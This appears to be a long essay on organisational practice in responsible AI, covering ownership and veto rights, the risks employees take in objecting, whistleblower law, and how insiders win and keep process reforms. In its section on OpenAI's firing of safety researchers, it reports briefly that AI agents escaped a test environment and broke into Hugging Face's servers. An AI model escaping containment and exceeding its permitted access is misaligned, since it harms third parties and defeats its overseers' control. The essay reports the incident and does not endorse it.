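Stronger connections look like the best choice for the hiring company. Its contract could require the supplier to show that people who use screen readers had completed the page, and its own designers could then test the assembled form. Clearer boundaries alone could backfire, because they also make it clearer what each person may ignore. Nineteen months of meetings would probably produce a better form, but few companies would wait that long.

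### Why commitment isn't enough

*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, November 2026) reports on interviews with 14 people who worked on AI for combating human trafficking, including developers, researchers and investigators. Nearly everyone in this field is committed to a moral cause.

Some practitioners knew what they ought to do but couldn't do it. D was developing a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea and wanted to spend time with the people who would use it, but D's fellowship provided neither the resources nor the mandate. L, a technology developer, didn't act because L thought ethical questions were for the people who apply a technology, not those who build it. More money and authority would have helped D, whereas L needed someone to make clear that developers are responsible too.

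Do-Ngoc and Carmel think a concern can also disappear before anyone considers acting on it. When they asked an investigator whether using demographic data could lead to racial profiling, the investigator had almost nothing to say. Another investigator recognised the privacy problem in combining personal data but decided that catching traffickers mattered more. A concern can even shape a tool and still have no effect because few people adopt the tool, as happened with a model for assessing vulnerability.

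One interviewee, G, did have authority to match their responsibility. G handled trafficking victims' data at an international organisation. Because G's unit existed to protect those victims, G could refuse to share the data with law enforcement without having to rely on courage or persuasion.

The study relies on people's own accounts and includes no trafficking survivors. But it treats responsible AI as something people work out in particular jobs, which helps explain why shared principles lead to such different behaviour. The investigators and the protection staff all wanted to reduce exploitation, but they had learned in their jobs to worry about different mistakes.

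Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, brings together much of the earlier research and finds four barriers: the belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, modularity, and organisational culture. Ruster sorts barriers and remedies by whether they concern an organisation's purpose, its rules and incentives, its procedures, or the technical settings of a system. The barriers occur at all four levels, but technical remedies, such as software for measuring bias, address only procedures and settings.

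Ruster relies heavily on Widder's work, so the synthesis isn't independent support for it. The sorting is a matter of judgement, but it is still a useful check on a proposed reform. With better testing software, for example, the accessibility lead would learn more about the faulty page but wouldn't get three more weeks.

### One named owner with a veto

Veto power is one remedy for responsibility without authority. In a workshop described by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, participants raised the importance of being able to veto when they discussed barriers to responsible AI. Ali and colleagues' interviewees also wanted the authority to require changes before a launch. In its simplest form, the remedy is to name one person who answers for the harm a product does and can stop it from launching.

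At the hiring company, this would fix three of the four failures. The disability organisation would have one person to ask, rather than nobody or six people. The owner couldn't blame the supplier, because the owner would be responsible for finding out whether the supplier had tested the page. The owner also wouldn't need the product manager's permission to spend three weeks on repairs. But if the head of sales secretly got the veto overturned, the person who really made the decision could still avoid answering for it.

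However, naming an owner can leave that person isolated. Some product teams in Ali and colleagues' study saw ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand all the work to the ethics staff, even when only the product team understood the model. Having a named owner gives such teams a better excuse to do this. A team that fears a veto may also show the owner as little as possible, and as late as possible.

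The blame is also lopsided, because everyone can see the delay a veto causes but not the harm it prevents. After ten vetoes, the owner has annoyed ten product managers and may be unable to prove that any of the vetoes was justified. Dave left his job because he faced delivering that kind of unwelcome news without the authority to back it up. A veto would have given him the authority, but he would still have had to deliver the news alone.

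If the owners of an ethical process answer for every harm but not for good products that never launch, their safest choice is to block anything doubtful. They should therefore have to justify a veto as carefully as an approval.

Shared sign-off seems to solve the problem of isolation, since six managers can support one another against the head of sales. It can also catch more faults. If a careful reviewer misses a fault 40% of the time, five such reviewers working independently would all miss it about 1% of the time (0.4⁵).

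People check less carefully when they know others are checking too. If five department heads review a project independently and each has only a 15% chance of noticing a fault, all five will miss it 44% of the time (0.85⁵), which is worse than one careful reviewer who misses it about 40% of the time. To match that reviewer, each of the five would need about a 17% chance of noticing it. If they all read the same summary and it leaves out the fault, adding more signatures makes no difference. After the launch, the company is unlikely to discipline five department heads for something each of them half-checked.

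A single owner can end up with all the blame, while a group can share it so widely that nobody feels responsible. A company can avoid most of both problems by making different people responsible for the evidence and the decision. The design lead would certify that people who use screen readers had completed the form, and the data scientist would certify the selection rates. Each would answer for the one fact they had personally checked, and the owner would answer for the decision to launch.

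An executive could still overrule the owner, but only in writing, and would then answer for the result. This deals with the fourth failure, because responsibility moves to whoever makes the final decision. It also gives the owner some protection, since the record shows that they objected.

The owner shouldn't also be responsible for meeting the launch date. *What's my role?* (2024), which concerns safety-critical AI, cites a proposal to give conflicting responsibilities to different parties and to add separate oversight bodies. The owner's responsibility should also belong to a post, with a deputy, rather than to a particular person. Otherwise, the next reorganisation could remove the owner without anyone deciding to abolish the role.

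None of these studies compares companies that have such an owner with companies that don't. Support for a veto comes largely from people who lacked one, so they had good reason to notice its absence but little chance to discover what problems it might cause. Companies would be sensible to try the arrangement on a few products first and record all vetoes and overrides, with the reasons for each.

The company also has to decide who the owner reports to. If it is the head of sales, the owner may have to discuss a pay rise with someone whose launch they have just vetoed.

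## Power: who can raise a concern, and at what cost

Most people who object to a launch have no veto, and some could lose their jobs or the right to stay in the country.

### One objection, three people

Suppose that two weeks before launch, a contractor, a senior engineer and a director at the hiring company each find out that most blind applicants can't get past the page where they drag their previous jobs into order. Each has the same test results, explains them equally well and asks for three weeks to rebuild the page.

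The contractor's agreement is up for renewal at the end of the month. They have six weeks' savings, their visa depends on the job, and the agency could send a replacement on Monday. The senior engineer is a citizen with a permanent job and a year's savings, and nobody else understands how the form stores its data. The director could go for years without a salary, takes part in the launch meeting and would take months to replace.

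Here are some made-up numbers for what might happen to each of them:

| | Chance the page gets fixed | Chance of losing the job | Jobs lost per page fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 5% | 30% | 6 |
| Senior engineer | 25% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Director | 60% | 5% | 0.08 |

Although the objection is equally good in every row, contractors in this position would lose six jobs for every page they got fixed, while directors would get 12 pages fixed for every job they lost.

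If the contractor had the director's savings, they could afford to lose the job, but the company would have no more reason to listen, because the agency could still replace them quickly. If the engineer were on a work visa, their departure would hurt the company just as much, but the company would be less likely to believe a threat to leave. In the US, skilled workers on H-1B visas usually have at most 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor or make other arrangements.

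If a colleague learned how the form stores its data, the engineer could still afford to quit, but quitting would no longer endanger the launch. If the contractor took part in the launch meeting, the person who sets the date would hear about the page directly, not through a team lead who might not mention it.

Savings and immigration status mainly affect how much a person risks by objecting, while being hard to replace affects how much the company risks by ignoring them. A company that relies on objections to find its mistakes will therefore hear mostly from people who can object at little risk to themselves. If a contractor was the only person who tested a page, the company may never hear about its problems.

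### What engineers did about their concerns

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 people about their ethical concerns with software they had worked on, and interviewed 21 of them. The survey, which ran from May to August 2022, didn't define ethics or restrict the subject to AI. Respondents averaged 17 years of coding experience and lived mostly in North America and Europe. Only one interviewee worked for a "Big Tech" company at the time, so the study covers workplaces that research on ethics teams tends to miss.

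The most common concerns were about military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). They also varied in how much of the employer's business they called into question:

| Subject of the concern | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A fault in safety simulations for construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data entry error |
| A feature | Tracking employees through an app on their own phones | The manager shared the concern but rejected a fix as too much work |
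| A whole product | A model to find people likely to take on unsustainable debt | No change to the design could resolve the concern |
| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in raising it |

The crane engineer needed little power because serious accidents had already made everyone nervous about the simulations. At the other extreme, even the director in the thought experiment couldn't stop a payday lender from lending by objecting to its business.

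Some engineers proposed technical fixes. One had to write software that rounded property coordinates, and the rounding could wrongly deny people flood insurance. He had lost belongings in a flood himself, so he suggested that the software flag borderline cases for another check. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

Others argued from the company's interests. A machine learning researcher worried about surveillance got a project to switch from identifying faces to checking whether two pictures showed the same person, by pointing out that the team had too few staff for the harder task. Nobody had to agree with him about surveillance, but his argument gave the company no reason to avoid identification once it had more staff.

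People with less influence sometimes refused in secret. One deliberately built a poor system for getting past spam filters, and another only pretended to do the work. People in any position can do this, but managers can't learn from an objection they don't know about, and the next developer may do the job properly.

Refusing openly takes more leverage. An engineer working on hospital software thought a rushed update would endanger patients, and told his manager to write him up or fire him because he wasn't going to do it. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Another respondent moved to a different project and said their seniority made this possible. A third worked for a company where nobody had to take part in military projects. This kind of reform matters most to junior staff, because it lets them decline work without relying on seniority.

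Refusing work or resigning had mixed results. One person turned down a contract on ethical grounds, saw the company hire someone else, and wondered whether it would have been better to take the job and do it badly. But a contractor resigned and later heard that the client had cancelled the whole project. He thought a resignation could make a consulting firm look incapable of managing its work. How replaceable someone is therefore depends on the state of the project as well as the job, and a contractor may have more leverage than the table suggests if the client is already nervous.

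The interviewees and survey respondents described the same pressures as the thought experiment. Several said money had stopped them from acting, and one interviewee could afford to act because he had received life insurance money after his father died. Another said that Indian colleagues on H-1B visas often had to take whatever job was available. An aid worker's contract protected them from dismissal, but a director warned them that the sector was small and their career in it was more or less over. Hostile managers discouraged people from raising concerns, and so did friendly ones, because people didn't want to upset a boss they liked.

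Some people suffered a great deal over their ethical concerns. The engineer in the flood insurance case had quit several jobs over ethics and was once so distressed that he threw up in the car park before work. The ethics staff in earlier studies feared for their careers, but the people described here were mostly ordinary developers whose employers had never asked them to look for ethical problems.

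Widder and colleagues conclude that helping engineers spot problems isn't enough if they have no power to fix them. The study supports this well as a description of how participants saw their choices, but it can't show how often engineers face such choices, because people with a story to tell were more likely to respond. It also can't measure the effect of savings or a visa, since no two participants raised the same concern in the same workplace.

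### License to critique

People also keep quiet when they wouldn't lose their jobs for speaking up, because they expect colleagues to find the concern irrelevant or negative. License to critique is the freedom to raise concerns beyond those an official standard covers. The idea comes from research on companies' environmental standards, which can make some criticisms respectable while tacitly ruling out others. At the hiring company, the release criterion gives everyone a good reason to mention a gap between men and women, but it may also make a question about blind applicants sound off topic.

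In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied what gives or denies people the freedom to raise concerns by having 16 people in four existing teams play a card game. Two teams came from a US technology company; one worked on AI hardware for factories and the other gave ethical guidance. The third team came from a streaming company based in Europe, and the fourth was a group of activists.

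The game, *What Could Go Wrong?*, starts with a card naming a technology, such as autonomous food delivery. Players add cards naming a user or an event, such as "blind user", "random crashes" or "locusts", and the group discusses what could go wrong. Each team played for an hour and a half, and all but one player then compared the game with ethics discussions at work in an interview. If the hiring team had played it during scoping, the "blind user" card might have led them to the dragging problem a year earlier.

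At work, the company teams kept to what they considered in "scope", usually problems they had the time and authority to fix with a technical change. One woman had heard that she was "too negative" and was saving her disagreements for what she felt most strongly about. Another wouldn't have mentioned the monitoring software on company laptops if managers had been present. A woman without an engineering background said that if an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she would wonder whether she was mistaken herself.

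A manager's presence doesn't always silence a group. The ethics guidance team played with its manager present, and its members said they felt free to speak. But they had worked together on ethics for some time and saw one another as peers, which is probably unusual.

The game did get people to say new things. The "random crashes" card prompted one player to tell his team that he had worked on a robot that killed its operator. The team often discussed safety, but he had never mentioned the death before.

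There was little sign that such talk would carry over into work. Players felt free to speak because nothing they said would affect a real product. One had seen the same thing in earlier ethics training, where people discussed imaginary cases openly but became defensive when discussing their own projects. Widder and colleagues conclude that games are unlikely to change products directly but may help people find allies, and one player said the game had shown her who her allies were. Their conclusion is a believable prediction, but it rests on interviews, and the researchers didn't observe what the teams decided afterwards.

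A discussion must have consequences to change anything, but people speak less freely when it does. A company could partly solve this by playing the game during scoping and writing down the concerns without names. Someone outside the team could then choose which concerns the team must answer before launch.

### Management's side

Managers sometimes have good reasons to keep information private or overrule an objection. *An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022) examined conflicts between AI organisations and their staff through three online workshops in 2021. The organisers recruited the 19 participants, 15 of them men, from their personal contacts. Two participants had left jobs over ethics, one because they thought the company was profiting from its customers' ignorance, and the other after spending about six months trying to get an employer to stop relying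 on flawed research.

Ryan and colleagues mostly sympathise with employees, but they accept that managers may better understand the wider situation a product fits into. They also warn practitioners against settling ethical questions alone, because their priorities may differ from those of the society that will use the product.

One of their workshop exercises shows why someone needs the right to make the final decision. Developers disagree about a new social media platform. One group wants it to be free and to make money from targeted advertising, while the other wants to charge a fee and have no advertisements. Both have an ethical case, since a fee excludes people who can't afford it and targeted advertising depends on tracking people. Discussion might not settle this, so it is reasonable for a manager to choose, but that doesn't entitle the manager to hide the disagreement or punish the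 group that lost.

Confidentiality can protect people outside the company as well as the company's profits. If an engineer finds a flaw that exposes applicants' records, announcing it before anyone has fixed it would help thieves. But the people who enforce confidentiality rules may also benefit when staff stay silent.

For example, Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. Google said the paper didn't meet its standard for publication, which Gebru called a pretext for stifling criticism. She then left, and she and Google disagree about whether she resigned. A company can reasonably review its employees' papers, but Google's objection to the paper's quality would have been easier to believe if it had come from a reviewer with no stake in the technology.

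Employees can also be wrong. An engineer might report that the hiring software favours men without realising that the figures came from a version the team had already replaced. A manager who knows this can quickly explain it. Punishing the engineer would be a mistake, because people can't tell in advance which of their concerns will turn out to be right, and the next engineer with a valid concern would keep quiet. But a manager doesn't have to keep reopening a decision for someone who has no new evidence.

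### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

All of these issues came up in October 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. In July, the company had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

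OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information and broke clear policies. The company described a pattern of misconduct with several violations but didn't disclose the specifics (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It also said publicly that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

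In a joint letter, the researchers denied leaking concerns to a news site about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and denied acting improperly in their dealings with METR. Korbak said the company told him, orally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but they hadn't finished doing so. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

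OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They set a deadline of 13 November and also asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

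Much of both accounts could be true. Korbak could have been doing his job when he talked to METR and still have broken a rule about how to do it. Employees can legitimately want private conversations, and a company can legitimately dislike disappearing messages because it can't check afterwards what employees disclosed. The central dispute is whether OpenAI would have fired people who did the same things but had nothing to do with safety.

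An employee who broke a rule may still have been singled out for criticising the company. Suppose 30% of a company's internal critics and 30% of its other staff have broken some rule about information. If the company investigates half of the critics but only 5% of the others, and finds every breach by the people it investigates, it will catch 15% of the critics and 1.5% of the others. If it dismisses everyone it catches, critics will be ten times as likely to lose their jobs, even though every dismissal follows a real violation. This example doesn't establish that OpenAI did this. To find out, someone would need to know how the company chose whom to investigate and what it did about similar breaches by other staff.

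The public evidence therefore can't show that OpenAI retaliated, or that the researchers did nothing wrong. It does show that whether raising a concern breaches a policy can depend on which app someone used or whether an IT request went through, as well as on what they said. OpenAI hasn't explained exactly how the three breached its policy, so a cautious colleague would probably avoid anything that might count as a breach, perhaps by telling an auditor less than the auditor needs to know.

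Before an outside audit starts, a Reformer could reduce this problem by getting the company to write down what staff may share with the auditors, through which channels, and who can advise on doubtful cases. The document would also help an honest employer by making a real breach easy to prove.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. California's Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against employees who report what they reasonably believe is a legal violation, including to a manager. SB 53, a state law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026 and adds protection for employees who work on the most serious safety risks. But it covers warnings only about catastrophic dangers, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

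SB 53 also protects those employees when they report a violation of the law itself. This gives Reformers at the largest AI developers an unusual opportunity, because the law requires these companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and allows the state to penalise them for not following it. If a published framework promises a particular test before launch and the company skips it, Reformers can raise the omission as a possible breach of the law, not just of an internal process. Promises that appear only in an internal handbook don't have this effect.

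US federal law has no general whistleblower protection for people who work in AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion article from August, explains that the law protects private-sector employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that warnings about AI safety generally don't qualify. The article says it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who warned the government about the Hugging Face risk beforehand.

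The article supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken the law. Two senators had proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August, both the bill and the amendment were still proposals.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is broader in some ways. It covers contractors, trainees and job applicants as well as employees. If someone is penalised after making a protected report, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. That would make a big difference in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where motive is hard to establish. But the report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the listed areas, such as product safety or data protection, or conduct that defeats the purpose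 of those rules. The AI Act is due to add breaches of its own requirements to the list from August 2026.

These laws offer little protection to someone who complains that their employer has a bad process. Suppose a designer at the hiring company says that the page illegally discriminates against blind applicants. US disability law forbids retaliation against people who oppose such discrimination, so the designer may well be protected. A colleague who says the company should test every product with disabled people, rather than rely on a one-page questionnaire, probably isn't. Such testing might prevent ten unlawful pages, but choosing the questionnaire doesn't break the law.

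One reason for the limit is that a court can compare what a company did with a legal requirement, but has no obvious standard for deciding whether a review should take three days or three weeks. If the law protected every such complaint, managers might face a legal claim whenever they dismissed someone who had disagreed with them. The "substantial and specific" test in the US bill is a sensible compromise because it would cover an engineer who could explain how a rushed review was about to put people in danger, but not one who only preferred a longer review.

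Legal protection also doesn't remove every risk of speaking up. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but a contractor with six weeks' savings can't count on the same outcome.

An employer could fill part of the gap itself by promising in its contracts not to dismiss anyone for criticising a process through an agreed channel. For contractors hired through an agency, the company would have to put the same promise in its contract with the agency. Otherwise a contractor could still lose the job without being dismissed, because the company could let the agreement run out at the end of the month.

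## How insiders get a process changed, and whether the change lasts

Suppose the designer at the hiring company still has a job and wants a permanent rule that no page launches until five people who use screen readers have completed it. The designer has no authority to make it a rule, so they need to rely on something the company already takes seriously. They could attach the rule to an existing review, present it as a matter of product quality, cite coming regulation or customers' demands, recruit a senior sponsor, or act with colleagues.

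### Where Reformers find power

Attaching the rule to an existing review may take little more than an extra question. The designer picks a review that every product has to pass, such as the security review, and persuades whoever owns the form to add a box for the screen-reader result. The data scientist who added fairness questions to a privacy assessment did much the same. The security reviewers, who can already hold up a launch, can then do so over the screen-reader result. This fails if they don't know what a good result looks like and accept whatever is in the box. The question also disappears if the company drops the review.

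A designer can present an accessibility rule as a matter of product quality by recording a faulty page as a bug, showing that people can't finish the form on it, and then proposing a standard test to catch similar bugs. This relies on the company's existing commitment to fixing things that don't work. *Values by Design Imaginaries* (Wong, 2020) describes how Laura, a researcher at an education technology company, used bug-tracking software to list the ethical changes her team had postponed, so that she could keep raising them. But product managers often rank bugs by how many customers they affect, so a fault that stops only blind applicants may stay near the bottom. The approach also fails if the product does exactly what the company wants, as with software that monitors employees.

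A designer who cites regulation or customers has to find a requirement, get a lawyer or salesperson to confirm that it matters, and turn it into a test. The designer's influence comes from the regulator's fines or the customer's money. The threat of press coverage can also give staff influence, and some interviewees in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

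Even a vague law can help. Research on corporate privacy cited in the same study found that ambiguous rules made companies rely on their own privacy experts' judgement, which gave those experts more power. However, a government can delay or withdraw a rule, and a lawyer may find a cheaper way to comply than the designer had in mind.

To recruit a sponsor, the designer looks for an executive who controls launches, shows them a recording of a blind applicant getting stuck, and asks for one specific decision, such as an instruction to all product teams. The designer can then rely on the executive's authority only while the executive stays in the job and is willing to annoy other executives. A reorganisation can end the arrangement suddenly, and a sponsor may lose interest once the rule delays one of their own products.

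Staff can act collectively by finding colleagues who share their concern, agreeing on a demand and presenting it together. This puts pressure on the company because it needs its staff. It fails if the company can easily do without the staff involved, or if managers can satisfy them without changing anything.

Wong (2025), in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, describes the case of Francine, who worked on accessibility at a large business software company. She and a colleague learned that a client involved in harming migrant families at the US border wanted help with its software, so they drafted a letter explaining that this work violated their personal values. A senior executive replied, in effect, "do your job", and warned that refusing this client could lead to anyone stopping work over their values. Management then hired an outside contractor to help the client.

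Francine no longer had to do the work, but the client still got the company's help. She and her colleague had written about their own values because that felt safest, but this let management treat the matter as a staffing problem. If they had asked for a rule about which clients the company would serve, using a contractor would not have met their request, though two people would have had little chance of getting the rule.

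### Soft resistance

Francine's letter was unusually direct. Many of the 12 UX professionals whom Wong interviewed worked more quietly, trying to change what their companies valued while appearing to carry on with ordinary business. *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals’ Values Work* (2021) calls this soft resistance and groups the tactics by goal: making room for UX staff to deal with social values, getting others in the company to see those values as relevant, and changing the company's processes.

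Britney, a user researcher, was worried about workers who had to spend 90% of their day using her company's software. She didn't expect product managers to act for the workers' sake, so she warned the managers that a wider release could bring bad press and damage customers' trust, which the company called its most important value. Genevieve, a product designer, had considered proposing features to help workers unionise under the label "team collaboration" tools, but hadn't done it.

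The resistance is "soft" because it is partial and relies on some of the business thinking it challenges. Britney gave managers a reason to avoid bad press, but a company could also do that by keeping complaints quiet. Genevieve disguised her feature, and if nobody knows what it is for, nobody will defend it when a later team wants to remove it.

*Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace* (2024) recommends making these small tactics part of a strategy so that they add up to something larger, but accepts that bigger changes may have to come from higher in the organisation. The designer, for example, might use the first repaired page to get a standard test adopted, so that nobody has to repeat the argument for the next page.

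### Getting colleagues to notice a problem

All these routes are easier if colleagues can see the problem for themselves. Shilton's *Finding Values Levers* uses the term "values levers" for activities that start new conversations about social values and help a team agree to treat those values as design criteria. The idea came from three years of observation at a university centre in Los Angeles, where engineers wrote software that collected data about people through their phones.

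The engineers routinely tested their prototypes on themselves. Shilton (2015) explains in *That's Not An Architecture Problem!* that they began to worry about privacy once they were handing over their own locations and answering questions about their own sleep and eating. Privacy then became one of the group's design principles. Working with people from other fields also helped, because statisticians' questions about which data were worth collecting led to debates about sharing and security.

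Shilton then studied a team redesigning the basic architecture of the internet. When its members put webcams in their own office, they noticed that their system created a privacy problem by automatically copying data across many servers. But they found it harder to imagine their users, who could be anyone, and they were spread across ten campuses, with fewer chances for casual conversation.

A Reformer can use levers without asking for a new process, because teams already test prototypes. For example, the hiring company's engineers could try filling in their own form using only a keyboard. But Shilton counted a lever as successful if it opened a discussion of ethics, and both teams in the study were academic. A commercial team could have a good discussion and still launch as planned.

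Some colleagues don't think the discussion concerns them. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, spent about 22 hours observing meetings at a technology organisation that had responsible AI (RAI) templates, training and coaching. Data scientists mostly ignored these resources. One team filled in its templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered that the project had none.

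The researchers responded with "sticky stories", short, invented accounts of harm that a person's own AI system might cause. They designed software to make the stories concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant. In one, a system that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing work on a building's accessible lift because it gets little use. The only employee who depends on the lift is then trapped in it for hours.

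They tested the stories in one of the field's few controlled experiments. Twenty-nine practitioners looked for possible harms in their own projects, first without any stories. They then did a similar task with either sticky stories or ordinary AI-written ones of about the same length. The averages were:

| Stories in the second task | Minutes on first task | Minutes on second task | New categories of harm found in second task |
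|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 8.3 | 0.31 |
| Sticky | 5.4 | 16.6 | 1.38 |

Practice can't easily explain the difference, because both groups had done the first task without stories. But participants spent some of the extra time reading, since they could ask for more stories, and one spent 31 minutes working through five. The stories may also have supplied some of the new categories. That would still be useful if the harms were real, but the software chose the most severe stories, so a team might focus on a dramatic accident and overlook a common nuisance.

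Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection. The three who had read ordinary stories mostly had vaguer plans. Nine replies are too few to show that the stories changed anyone's work. A company could get better evidence by adding sticky stories to half its teams' compulsory assessments and comparing what the two groups changed before launch.

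### The business case, premise by premise

Britney's warning about bad press is a version of the business case, probably the most common argument for ethical processes. In full, it goes like this:

1. Harmful products cost companies money through lawsuits, bad press, lost customers and repairs.
2. Preventing a harm before launch costs less than dealing with it afterwards.
3. The proposed process would prevent enough harm to pay for itself.
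4. Managers adopt and keep processes that save money.
5. Managers will therefore adopt and keep this one.

Harm costs a company money only if the people harmed can make it pay. A hiring company doesn't lose a sale when a blind applicant gives up on the application form.

Preventing faults is often cheaper than dealing with them later, and practitioners in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* used this argument with their managers. But some faults are never reported, and these cost the company nothing.

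It is also hard to show that a process pays for itself. Most of those practitioners said they lacked measures of their work's real effect. Even when shown good figures, a manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's launch may not care about a lawsuit in three years.

The usual objection to the business case is that it works only when the ethical choice is also profitable. Laura faced this problem when she tried to include more students from tribal colleges in her research. A marketing colleague who cared about helping people told her there were too few of these students to justify a marketing strategy. She considered grouping them with rural students, which would make a stronger business case, but a product that suits rural students could still fail to meet the needs of students at a tribal college.

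To test the argument and the objection, suppose the hiring company discovers the faulty page just before launch, and a three-week delay would cost $600,000. Launching anyway carries a 10% chance of a $4 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $400,000, so the business case favours launching. If a new law raised that chance to 20%, the expected cost would be $800,000 and the business case would favour waiting. The page is equally faulty for blind applicants whatever the chance of a lawsuit, so the objection is right about this decision.

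The designer's rule looks better over a year. Suppose the company launches 20 products in that time, and two have a fault like this. Testing every prototype costs $10,000 per product, and each early repair costs $20,000. If the tests catch both faults, the rule costs $240,000 and avoids $800,000 in expected legal costs. The designer can honestly tell managers that it will save $560,000 a year.

But eventually a fault will get past the early tests and turn up two weeks before a launch. Breaking the rule would then save $200,000, so the financial argument that got the rule adopted becomes an argument for an exception. If exceptions become common, teams lose their reason to test early, and the company loses a rule worth $560,000 a year. A manager responsible for all 20 products might see that risk, but a product manager responsible for one launch probably won't.

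Reformers can still make the business case, which may be the quickest way to get a rule adopted, but the objection shows that they need something else to protect the rule when following it is expensive. One option is to give the power to grant exceptions only to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date.

### Project Maven and Google's AI Principles

The best-known reform that staff won by acting collectively began in 2017, when Google started work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

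Unlike Francine's letter, this one asked for a rule, and its mention of contractors ruled out the solution that Francine's managers chose. The signatories also had far more power, because Google was competing for skilled engineers and couldn't easily replace thousands of them.

In June 2018, Google told staff it wouldn't renew the contract. Within a week, Pichai published AI Principles that listed applications Google wouldn't pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. This was less than the employees had asked for, since Google said it would continue to work with the military in other areas. The protest probably explains much of the timing, although press coverage also put pressure on the company.

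Google set up a review process to apply the principles. A responsible innovation team made the first assessment, senior experts advised, and a council of executives handled the hardest cases. By December 2018, Google said it had carried out more than 100 reviews and was holding back a general-purpose facial recognition service. The protest had therefore led to a standard, a review procedure and at least one product decision unrelated to drones.

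The arrangement later weakened. In January 2024, Wired reported that Google was splitting up the responsible innovation team, whose founder had left the role. That April, Google fired dozens of employees after protests against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025, it replaced its AI principles with a version that no longer listed applications it wouldn't pursue. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development.

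The new version still promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Those are real commitments, but they leave more to the reviewers' judgement than the old list, which let an employee object to a product because it was a weapon. The employee would now have to argue that this particular weapon was unacceptable.

Google's military work grew after the change. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded Google and three other AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December 2025, the department chose a government version of Google's Gemini as the first model on its new AI platform for staff. The revised principles may not have caused either deal, because the old ones also allowed some military work.

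### What makes a reform last

Google's ban on weapons lasted nearly seven years, a long time for a company policy. But Google had written the ban itself and could remove it without anyone else's consent. If the ban had been part of a contract with employees, Google would have had to negotiate before dropping it. The reform had also depended on Google's fear of losing employees, and by 2024 the company was willing to fire protesters.

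A review can lose its power even if its standards stay the same. At Francine's company, an accessibility team used to check every release, about once every four months, and could block one that failed. Some designers resented this and called the team the "accessibility police". One complained of having to design for the "lowest common denominator". The company eventually made the reviews voluntary and told the team to stop commenting on design.

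Wong attributes this partly to the team's failure to manage other people's feelings and seem helpful. That may be true, but any team that blocks launches will make enemies, however polite it is. The team might have kept its power longer if it had found faults early enough for designers to fix them easily, or if more executives had needed its approval to win customers. The account comes from two employees, so there may have been other reasons.

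*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* gives a broader picture of what practitioners thought would make ethics work last. It sorts what they described in late 2019 into common practices, newer ones that were starting to appear, and those they hoped for:

| Question | Common | Emerging | Hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the company act? | After outside pressure | Some reviews look for problems first | It routinely anticipates risks |
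| How does it measure success? | Mostly by revenue and product use | Some company-wide measures of ethical risk | Results include effects on society |
| Who is responsible? | Often unclear | Several teams share responsibility | Ethics is part of all product work |
| How does it settle conflicts? | People rely on their own values and contacts | Rigid incentives discourage people from addressing them | Decisions follow the company's stated values |

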